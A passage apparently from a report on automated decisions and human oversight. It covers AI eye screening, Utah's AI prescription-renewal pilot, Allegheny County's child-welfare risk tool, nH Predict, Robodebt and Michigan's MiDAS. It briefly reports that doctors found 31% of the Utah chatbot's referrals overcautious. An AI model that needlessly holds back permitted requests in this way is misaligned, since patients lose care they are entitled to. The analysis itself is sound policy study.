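The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour on those days, 40% more than the 1.14 on other days. The specialists examined about 1.12 diabetes patients per hour either way, so the gain came from patients the machine cleared. This still helped other people, because each cleared patient freed a place for someone else, and the specialists saw more serious cases. But the specialists did not schedule more eye treatments per day.

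People from the company that makes the system took part in both later trials, and all three trials had more controlled conditions than an ordinary clinic.

### Use and results in practice

Few American patients have had the exam. For *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US*, Shah, Sokol and colleagues (2024) searched the records of almost five million people with diabetes. Fewer than one in a thousand had received an AI eye exam by the end of 2023, according to Modern Retina's *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*. The maker says over 1,000 clinics have the system.

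The machine also did worse in a German diabetes hospital. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) used it on 875 inpatients, without drops and without retaking pictures that the software rejected. Only 63.4% got a result. Those who did were 46 years old on average, while those who didn't were over 60. Compared with an eye doctor's examination, the software overestimated the severity of the disease in 41% of the patients with a result and underestimated it in 4.8%.

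Overestimating disease is safer than underestimating it, but some overestimates use up a specialist's appointment. A clinic that allows eye drops and retakes should get more usable pictures, as in the 2017 trial, which got them from 96.1% of patients. *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, in Retinal Physician, describes an English evaluation of eight systems that flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible disease, depending on the system.

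### When a less accurate machine finds more disease

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes, of whom 200 have disease that a specialist should see. At roughly the accuracy of the 2017 trial, a machine used on everyone would find about 174 of them, miss 26 and wrongly refer 74 other people. A specialist who makes no mistakes but sees only half of the patients would find 100.

The comparison assumes that attendance is 50% and that people with the disease are as likely to attend as everyone else. The table shows how the comparison changes with attendance.

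| Patients who reach the specialist | Cases the specialist finds | Cases the machine finds | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 174 | 114 |
| 50% | 100 | 174 | 74 |
| 70% | 140 | 174 | 34 |
| 87% | 174 | 174 | 0 |
| 95% | 190 | 174 | −16 |

The specialist does better only if more than 87% of patients attend, and real attendance is often much lower. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) cites yearly exam rates of 50–60% among Americans with diabetes on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. The rates are 30–40% in smaller health systems and among low-income city patients. One Californian patient told KFF Health News that he used to take a bus to the specialist, have his pupils dilated and wait a week for the result.

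Assessing a reviewer who corrects a machine involves comparing decisions about the same people, but automated eye screening and screening by a specialist reach different people. A patient who can't afford a morning off work to see a specialist doesn't benefit from the specialist's better judgement. Socioeconomic context, which mostly revealed harms from automation in the earlier cases, can therefore count in favour of removing a person from the decision.

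However, patients found to have the disease still need to see a specialist for treatment. If 64% of those correctly referred do so, the same share as among flagged patients in the youth trial, about 111 of the 174 get there. The machine's lead over a specialist with 50% attendance then shrinks from 74 patients to 11, and it disappears once the specialist's attendance passes about 56%. AI screening may improve follow-up. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) found that, across six studies, patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral after AI screening as after the usual arrangements. The researchers rated this evidence as low-certainty, partly because some clinics had also added reminders or phone calls.

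A Rwandan trial in the review helps explain the effect. The machine screened everyone, but some of the patients it flagged got their results immediately, while others waited three to five days for a human grader. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. A human grader could also give immediate results, but only if someone trained were available whenever a patient was screened.

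England's national screening programme uses human readers. It photographs patients' eyes and sends the pictures to as many as three trained graders. In 2017–18 it screened 2.2 million people, 82.7% of those it invited. At that attendance, a perfect reader would find 165 of the 200 cases in the example, almost as many as the machine. Much of the access argument therefore supports moving the camera closer to the patient. It also supports removing the reader where a health system has too few graders or has never organised them, as in much of the world.

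### What patients could lose

Screening is of little use to someone who can't get treatment. Wilson and Jungner's standard criteria for screening programmes require facilities for diagnosis and treatment to be in place first. A clinic that installs a camera in a district with no eye surgeon may only tell people they are going blind. False alarms make this worse by adding people to the queue for a specialist. In the worked example, 74 of the 248 people in the queue don't need to be there.

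The machine also misses diseases it was not built to find. In the 2017 trial, it did not flag 6 of the 11 people whose optic nerves had a shape that can indicate glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration, though the trial was not designed to test this. A person who would otherwise have had no exam is no worse off, but someone who skips a full exam because of a negative result might lose their sight to glaucoma. Clinics should therefore tell patients that the test checks for only one disease.

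Another worry is that poor patients will be examined by a machine while rich ones still see a doctor. In Shah and colleagues' data, almost half of the Americans who had the AI exam were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other kinds of eye imaging. The exam may be reaching people who had received too little eye care, or it may be giving them a cheaper substitute for a doctor. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how quickly the flagged patients saw a specialist. In the youth trial, those who did not follow up were more often Black or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but the group was too small to support a conclusion.

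Patients may consider the AI exam at least as good as one by an eye-care provider. In the same trial, 85% of those who had the AI exam said they would be likely to choose it next time, and 57% said the same of a provider's exam.

Bainbridge's worry about lost practice could apply to graders. The best system in the English evaluation would take 77% of screenings out of their queue. They would then see mostly suspicious pictures, and new graders would have fewer chances to learn how much healthy eyes vary. In the English researchers' model, a human grader checks a random 10% of the pictures that the machine clears. This quality check would also give graders some practice with normal eyes.

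Camera operators need practice too. In the German hospital, the software could not analyse 47% of the pictures a medical student took on the first day, but it could analyse all of those taken on the fourth. After a 196-day break during the pandemic, it could not analyse 19% of the student's pictures.

### Who pays for a missed diagnosis

When a doctor misses a disease, the patient can complain to the doctor or sue. If a machine misses it, the nurse who took the photographs could easily become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an error they had little control over. The maker of IDx-DR has partly addressed this by accepting contractual liability in place of the clinicians who use the system. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional.

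Making the company pay for its software's mistakes puts the cost on the party that can best reduce them. A clinic can't retrain the software, and a nurse can't tell from the screen that a result is wrong. Liability also gives the company a reason not to sell the software for uses in which it performs badly. Uber, by contrast, settled with Herzberg's family but left its operator to face a criminal charge.

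But liability doesn't fully close the responsibility gap. A test with 87% sensitivity will miss about 13 of every 100 cases even when it works as the maker promised, so a patient may find it hard to show that anything went wrong. The patient must also discover the error, perhaps years later, and prove that earlier treatment would have helped. Some patients will want someone to explain the mistake as well as compensate them. And the maker is unlikely to pay if the machine correctly referred a patient who then could not get an appointment.

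### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial that could extend the argument from diagnosis to prescribing. State officials waived the usual rules so that an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The patient confirms their identity and answers health questions, and the software checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy, or pass the case to a doctor.

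*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that the trial covered 190 common medicines at $4 per renewal and excluded pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections. The software may not start a new medicine or change a treatment plan. Doctors were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the software would handle that class alone. In July 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Associated Press) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order, so the trial had not yet tested removing them.

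TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarised the results the state released for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. Per 1,000 requests, the software recommended 720 renewals, and the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for about 65 of them. Without a reviewer, those 65 prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy.

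Some of the 65 would probably have been harmless. But the doctors relied on information the software had gathered, so they could not easily notice a question it had left out. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News in *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients who come in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, which a clinician can then investigate. Agreement with doctors also can't support Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz's claim that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Supporting that claim would require comparing patients' outcomes or using an independent standard like the one in the 2017 eye trial.

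Oversight of the Doctronic trial has been weaker than oversight of eye screening. The FDA told Politico that the matter was outside its purview. The five members of the board that supervises the trial are AI specialists, and none is a doctor. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board, who learned of the trial from the news, asked the state to stop it. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the software, but Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about the company's accountability if an error injures a patient.

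The access argument is also harder to apply to Utah's trial, because everyone in it has already seen someone who prescribed the medicine, whereas many people who get the eye exam would otherwise have had none. Some may still run out of tablets because they can't get or afford another appointment, which could be more dangerous for a person with high blood pressure than an unreviewed renewal. The state could test this by counting how many users had previously gone without their medicine and checking whether they took it more regularly afterwards without more side effects.

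## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports about children to investigate. They can check a computer's risk score against the family's original records and the details of the call, whereas doctors in Utah's trial checked prescription renewals using information the software had gathered. A fault in the county's software gave researchers a rare chance to see what staff do when the score is wrong.

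Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges child abuse as the law defines it, such as physical or sexual abuse. Most reports concern neglect or a risk of harm, such as a parent's drug use, and the county can choose whether to investigate these. A child may stay in danger if the county declines. In an investigation, a caseworker visits the home and talks to people who know the family, and a court may eventually place the child in foster care. This can bring a family help, but it can also be intrusive and traumatic.

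### From the call to the decision

In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores the risk to each child in a report. The screener who takes the call collects details of the allegation and looks up the family in the county's records. The screener then recommends for or against an investigation before running the tool. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision in every case.

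The model uses hundreds of pieces of data about the people in the report, including earlier reports, jail and court records, and use of public mental-health services. It does not use race. Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, but staff see only the highest score in the household.

The first version of the tool made two predictions: whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would go into foster care within two years if it did. The current version predicts only removal from the home, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan 2026). On its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services calls the score an estimate of the likelihood of "harm". An older version of the page called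 it a prediction of future involvement in child welfare, which is closer to what the model predicts. Removal is not the same as harm, because a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home and may never hear about one who is unsafe there.

If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, staff see a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. Staff see a low-risk notice for households with low scores and no young children, but they can investigate those families without special approval. Overriding the tool therefore takes more effort when staff want to leave a family alone than when they want to investigate.

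### When the scores were wrong

For more than a year after the tool's launch, some database queries returned zeros for families who had records, so the tool calculated their scores from incomplete histories. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with scores recalculated from the correct data. The fault made this comparison possible without an experiment that deliberately showed staff false scores for real children, which would have been unethical.

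The researchers used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out cases in which staff had no choice. They first checked whether staff paid any attention to the tool. Staff still investigated about 45% of reports after the tool arrived, but they chose different ones. Among families whose recalculated score was high enough for the default, staff investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards.

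However, staff did not simply follow the displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. The investigators, who do not see the score, then opened a case for more than half of the first group but only 15% of the second. Among families whose correct score would have triggered the default, staff investigated about the same share whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

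Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of families that the tool flagged for investigation by default, and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. Some of the 57% may have needed an investigation for other reasons. The approval rule also made it harder to decide against investigating, and a screener may be more afraid of missing a child in danger than of sending an investigator to a safe home.

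The "correct" score in this study is only the one the model would have produced from complete data. The results therefore show that staff could make up for missing records, which they could look up themselves, but not that they could tell when a properly calculated score was wrong about a child. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues could only study past decisions, so they could not test which features of the job had helped. They suggested that access to the original records mattered, as did the experience staff had gained before the tool existed.

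### Racial gaps with and without staff

About half of the reports in the county involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its population is Black. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy that removed staff from the decision and investigated every child with an algorithmic score of 15 or more. The policy would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points in the staff's decisions.

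Just before the paper's publication, the county told the researchers that their data had errors, including in how it identified individual children. The researchers repeated the analysis with new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
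|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

With the new data, the imaginary policy would investigate about 59% of these children, compared with about 47% under the staff, so the two are not perfectly matched. But if the policy investigated only the children whose scores were high enough for the default, roughly a quarter of the total, the gap would still be 11.7 points. The choice of cut-off therefore does not explain the result.

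The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone made the right decision for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. The corrected figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer thought anyone could say which was more accurate. Their measure counted a decision to investigate as right if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the child again. But an investigation can lead to foster care, so the decision affects the outcome used to judge it.

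Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county designed the tool for use with human supervision. They compared decisions on almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the county introduced the tool. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, and by 6 points among the reports with the highest scores. It also seems to have narrowed the gap in removals from the home, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

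Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool, so they have an interest in the result. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services nevertheless called an earlier version of their study "independent" in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), its summary of a Stanford evaluation. The Stanford researchers estimated that the gap in investigations had shrunk by 32%, but the estimate was not statistically significant. They also could not separate the tool's effect from that of policy changes the county made at the same time. Their first evaluation, in 2019, found no "large or consistent" racial differences in outcomes, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023).

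The table shows a much smaller change than the 3.3 points that Rittenhouse and colleagues found. They studied a longer period, counted reports instead of children and adjusted for differences between cases. Even in their data, the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and later widened again, although the improvement lasted among reports with the highest scores. It is therefore uncertain whether the tool made staff much fairer. There is better evidence that replacing the staff with the tool would have widened the gap.

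These studies also give different reasons for preferring staff who use the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the default that applies to high scores, which limits discretion, and they found less variation between screeners after 2016. Cheng and colleagues credit the staff's freedom to disagree with the score. Both could be right, because a default can restrain a screener whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's, while an exception lets staff deal with a family the default does not fit.

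If children in one group are in more danger, investigating both groups at the same rate could leave some of them unprotected, so a smaller gap is not automatically an improvement. A randomised trial in Colorado offers a better test of safety, because it recorded children's injuries as well as the agency's decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found that giving staff a similar score reduced racial differences in investigations among low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that it also reduced hospital admissions for injuries. But only 4% of the children in the Colorado system were Black. The trial also compared staff who had the score with staff who did not, so it provides no evidence for letting the score decide alone.

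### What the score leaves out

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out why staff disagreed with the tool. The workers complained that the score did not properly account for the allegation itself. One screener wanted to investigate a mother who had been reported again for withholding her daughter's prescribed mental-health medicine, although the tool had produced a low-risk notice.

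In another case, the score was 20 because the family had a long history with the county, including more than 50 uses of public behavioural health services. The child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in investigating. Staff also described anonymous callers who repeated an accusation soon after the county had investigated it and found the parents were coping. The new report could bring another high score, but the screener knew a colleague had just visited the home.

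Old records can mean different things in different cases. According to the researchers' blog post for GroupLens (2022), one worker checked a parent's criminal and medical history only for signs of drug abuse, and thought a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant. Most of the staff said they were not trying to reduce racial gaps. But Black families in the county tend to have more official records, so giving those records less weight would reduce the gap anyway. Staff also discussed difficult reports across cubicles, which may have kept some individual biases in check.

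These are the workers' own explanations, and nobody has tested how much each one contributed. The interviews also took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool.

The county has more data on poor families because they use more public services. If two mothers have depression, and one pays a private therapist while the other goes to a public clinic, only the second leaves a county record that the model can use. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the county's data warehouse covered 29 areas of social services. A caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance.

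The county stopped using welfare benefits as an input in 2018. It said that, for 45% of families, receiving benefits had been associated with a lower score. But public mental-health and criminal records can still distinguish poor families from richer ones. Earlier reports also affect the score, so a family that neighbours or officials watch closely can build up a history that raises its next score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) discusses research on how this over-surveillance becomes embedded in tools like Allegheny's.

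A high score can be right even when a family has more records than others. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty is a cause of maltreatment, so some poor children may really be in more danger. But a family that can't pay for heating may need money more than an investigator, and the score does not show which a family needs.

Screeners can correct for this only when someone reports a family. One report was about a 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and had not been to the dentist for five years. The dentist had known this and not reported it, which the screener put down to the boy being white. Screeners learned of the case only because somebody else reported it.

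### Why human review often fails

Evidence from other settings is less favourable to human review. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, and combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something.

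Adding the AI improved the result when people were better at the task, but adding a person made it worse when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people with better judgement than the machine know when to ignore it, while those with worse judgement override good advice.

A more recent analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses AI agents to find new studies, extract their results and update a meta-analysis with little human involvement. Among experiments that also tested AI alone, it also found a disadvantage to combining people with AI, of 0.35 standard deviations. The two estimates' margins of error overlap, so the difference between them does not show that people and machines have become worse at working together.

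Both analyses use a demanding standard, under which a doctor who improves with an AI's help but still does slightly worse than the AI alone would count as a failure. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to remove the doctor. It is less useful for a county whose model leaves out part of what the caller said, because the model alone would be doing a different job from the screener.

These results fit Ben Green's view, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), that human oversight generally fails to fix flawed government algorithms and weakens accountability for them. Green also argues that rules requiring oversight create a false sense of security, so an agency may adopt a bad system it would otherwise have rejected.

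The Allegheny staff are a partial counterexample to the claim that human oversight fails, since they caught many scores that were too low. Green's worry about accountability still applies. A screener can overrule a score but cannot change what the model predicts or which records it uses, and the county could point to the screener to avoid questions about both. If Green is right, an agency should have to show that its reviewers can catch the errors it expects them to catch, not just say that a person makes the final decision.

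One county's success is also weak evidence that such tools would work in others. By 2021, 26 American states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. Los Angeles County and Illinois had tried commercial models and dropped them because error rates were high and nobody could see how the models worked. Haim (2026) describes mixed results across child-protection studies, including better accuracy and smaller racial gaps but also closer surveillance of poor families. Eiermann, in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, warns that most studies of such tools cover a single jurisdiction, usually in criminal justice, and may not apply elsewhere.

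### When an employer discourages overrides

Health insurance shows how an employer can make human review useless. nH Predict, software from the UnitedHealth Group company naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. *Denied by AI* (Ross and Herman, 2023), an investigation for the health news site STAT, describes a nursing-home patient named Walter, whose insurer had hired naviHealth to manage such care. The software predicted a stay of 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director, the doctor in the loop, cited that figure in concluding that she had recovered enough to lose her coverage, and the insurer stopped paying two days later.

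In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minneapolis. The complaint, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al* (2023), alleges that the company set employees a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the length the software predicted. For a prediction of 16.6 days, that is about four hours. The target might have applied to an employee's average instead of to each patient, in which case someone with 50 such patients could have added about eight days in total. Any time beyond that for one patient would have had to come from another patient's stay.

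These allegations are unproven. Pennic (2023) reported that the lawsuit also claims the software is wrong 90% of the time. To test that claim, a court would need evidence about patients who accepted a refusal as well as those who challenged it. If the claim about the target is true, agreement between staff and software would not show whether the predictions were right, because employees had to follow the software to meet the target.

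In Allegheny County, by contrast, managers did not expect staff to follow the score in every case. A screener who doubted it could look at the original records, ask a colleague and take the case to a supervisor. An insurance employee with the same doubts and a full medical file might still approve the software's date if approving a longer stay would count against them. More training in how the software works would not remove that pressure.

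The county's staff lack feedback on their past decisions, which would help them override the tool well. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that, at least before the tool was introduced, screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had investigated or turned away. Without that information, a confident screener could make the same mistake for years.

It is also unclear whether screeners who started after 2016 are as good at spotting wrong scores as those who started earlier. The county requires screeners to make a recommendation before running the tool. This should give them practice in judging cases themselves, but only if they take that first recommendation seriously, which is harder after dozens of routine calls. The county could test the newer screeners on old reports with altered scores, though they may be more careful in a test than in their daily work.

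## Automated welfare debts in Australia and Michigan

Staff in Allegheny County made every decision themselves, with a score to help them. In the welfare systems that Australia and Michigan ran in the 2010s, a computer could determine that someone owed the government money and start collecting it before any official looked at the case.

### How Robodebt changed the work

Australians who receive income support while doing paid work must declare their earnings each fortnight, and their benefit falls in fortnights when they earn more. The law uses each fortnight's actual income so that people get help when they need it. Honest mistakes are common because pay can be irregular and an employer's pay period may not match the benefit fortnight.

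For some years, the Department of Human Services had compared these declarations with the yearly income that employers reported to the tax office. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined how the department's use of this comparison changed. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reprinted the inquiry's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

Before 2015, a difference between the two figures was only a reason to look further. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to give more detail about what it had paid. The department decided whether to raise a debt only after these checks.

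Robodebt, officially the Income Compliance Program, began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in 2016. It was meant to check 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years with as little work by officers as possible. Software compared the income reported by the employer with the income reported by the recipient, then sent the recipient a letter with instructions to confirm or correct the employer's figure online. If the recipient didn't reply, agreed with the figure or failed to explain the difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly between the fortnights of the period and recorded an overpayment wherever this average was high enough to reduce the benefit. The department then took money out of the person's current benefit or asked for repayments, and could add a 10% penalty, seize a tax refund or send debt collectors.

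Before Robodebt, a computer helped to gather and analyse information, and an officer decided and acted. Under Robodebt, the computer could do all four functions of a decision. It did not need advanced technology. Elea Wurth of the consultancy Deloitte, who studied the program for the Royal Commission, found no artificial intelligence in it and called it "relatively basic", as The New Daily (2023) reported.

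### The averaging error

A simplified example with invented rules shows what went wrong. A person earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year (13 fortnights), then loses the job and lives on a benefit for the second half. Recipients can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above that. The person truthfully declares no earnings while on the benefit and receives it in full.

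The employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 to get A$500 a fortnight, which is A$350 above the allowance, and calculates that the government should have withheld A$175.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight, from actual earnings | No benefit paid | A$0 |
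| Overpayment per fortnight, from averaged earnings | No benefit paid | A$175 |
| Debt claimed | None | A$175 × 13 = A$2,275 |

The person owes nothing, but a 10% penalty would raise the claim to A$2,502.50. The yearly total and the arithmetic are correct. The mistake is to assume that the person earned the money at an even rate.

The result also depended on the dates the employer had given the tax office. If the employer reported that the job lasted 13 fortnights, the software would spread A$13,000 over those fortnights only and find no debt. But employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year. Two people with the same job and the same honest declarations could therefore get different results if their employers reported the dates differently.

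Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are particularly unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. People who need a benefit for only part of a year often need it because their earnings have just changed, so the method was least reliable for many of the people the department used it on.

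### From the department's proof to the recipient's

In *Robodebt*, Moynihan defines automation as the use of data to create "digital defaults for decisions". Before Robodebt, a case with no further information would normally end without a debt. Under Robodebt, the lack of information led to a debt, so recipients had to prove that the department was wrong.

Recipients were less able than the department to get their old pay records, because the department could legally demand them from an employer, while a former employee could only ask. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the reviews went back about five years. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell an old employer that they had been on benefits.

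Many people never began looking for payslips. The department wrote to the addresses in its records, although people who had left the benefit years earlier might have moved. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. The designers left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Others confirmed the yearly figure as the letter asked, often because it was correct, but nobody warned them that this would lead to averaging. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. The notices didn't explain the calculation, so even a recipient with the right payslips might well not have known what to argue.

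### Warnings, refunds and compensation

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to cabinet the following month didn't mention averaging. It said no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the way the department assessed income would not change.

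From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, and by January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about debts that were plainly wrong. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but ministers defended it in public. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, had told recipients on television that they might end up in prison, according to Moynihan, although most of the letters concerned alleged overpayments, not fraud. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the scheme followed the law, after officials had given him a misleading account of the earlier advice.

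Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won because its members held that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients couldn't learn from them. When a woman named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

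In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaged income could not establish a debt without other evidence. The government conceded a second court case and stopped relying on averages alone that November. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

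The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It heard from families who had gone without necessities, and from the mothers of young people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

In 2022, recipients got about A$112 million in compensation from a first class action. They appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, which averages A$3,800 each. The law firm running the settlement expected to make fixed payments by March 2027 and to begin payments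 from mid-2028 to people who chose an individual assessment.

Few officials have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the country's anti-corruption body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials from the other department who were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015, and the second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the remaining four. It did not refer the two to prosecutors, because their key admissions to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

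### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan automated a more serious accusation than Robodebt's claims of debt. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued findings of unemployment fraud, which means that people had intended to deceive. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and reopened cases from as far back as 2007.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the software flagged a discrepancy in someone's records, sent the person a questionnaire, reached a decision by following a logic tree (a fixed series of branching rules), and began collecting the money. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had programmed it to find fraud if the person chose certain multiple-choice answers or did not return the questionnaire, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).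 An unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of intent, especially if it concerns a claim from several years ago and the person has since moved.

Northern Express described a claimant named Martin whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. The state wanted weekly figures, so she divided each payment in half. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and the computer classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name. Martin had averaged her income, as the Australian government did with its recipients' income, but on a smaller scale and with less effect, because her two weekly figures still added up to the right amount.

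### How often Michigan was wrong

The 93% error rate usually quoted for MiDAS comes from the first batch of computer-only fraud findings that the state reviewed. The state found no fraud in 20,965 of those 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). In August 2017, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency published broader results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

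| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 93% | 20,965 |
| Computer alone, full review | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

The 93% figure is therefore correct for the first batch, but 85% is the better estimate for decisions that no human checked. The full review left out 4,955 cases that people had already taken through the appeals process.

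The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. The 85% therefore measures how often accusations of fraud were wrong, not how often people owed nothing. That is still the rate that matters for the penalties, because a person who makes an honest mistake should repay the money but not pay a fine for dishonesty.

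Investigators were involved in the cases with the lower error rate, but this doesn't prove that they halved it, because the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. Even 44% is a very high error rate for fraud findings that a person had some part in. By May 2017 the state had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Federal officials later disallowed the practice. This was Robodebt's error with a 13-week period in place of a year, and staff involvement had not prevented it in almost 5,000 cases. The Allegheny screeners corrected scores by consulting records the tool had missed, but an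 investigator who has only a quarterly wage and is required to average it will reach the same wrong answer as the computer.

### Penalties and lawsuits in Michigan

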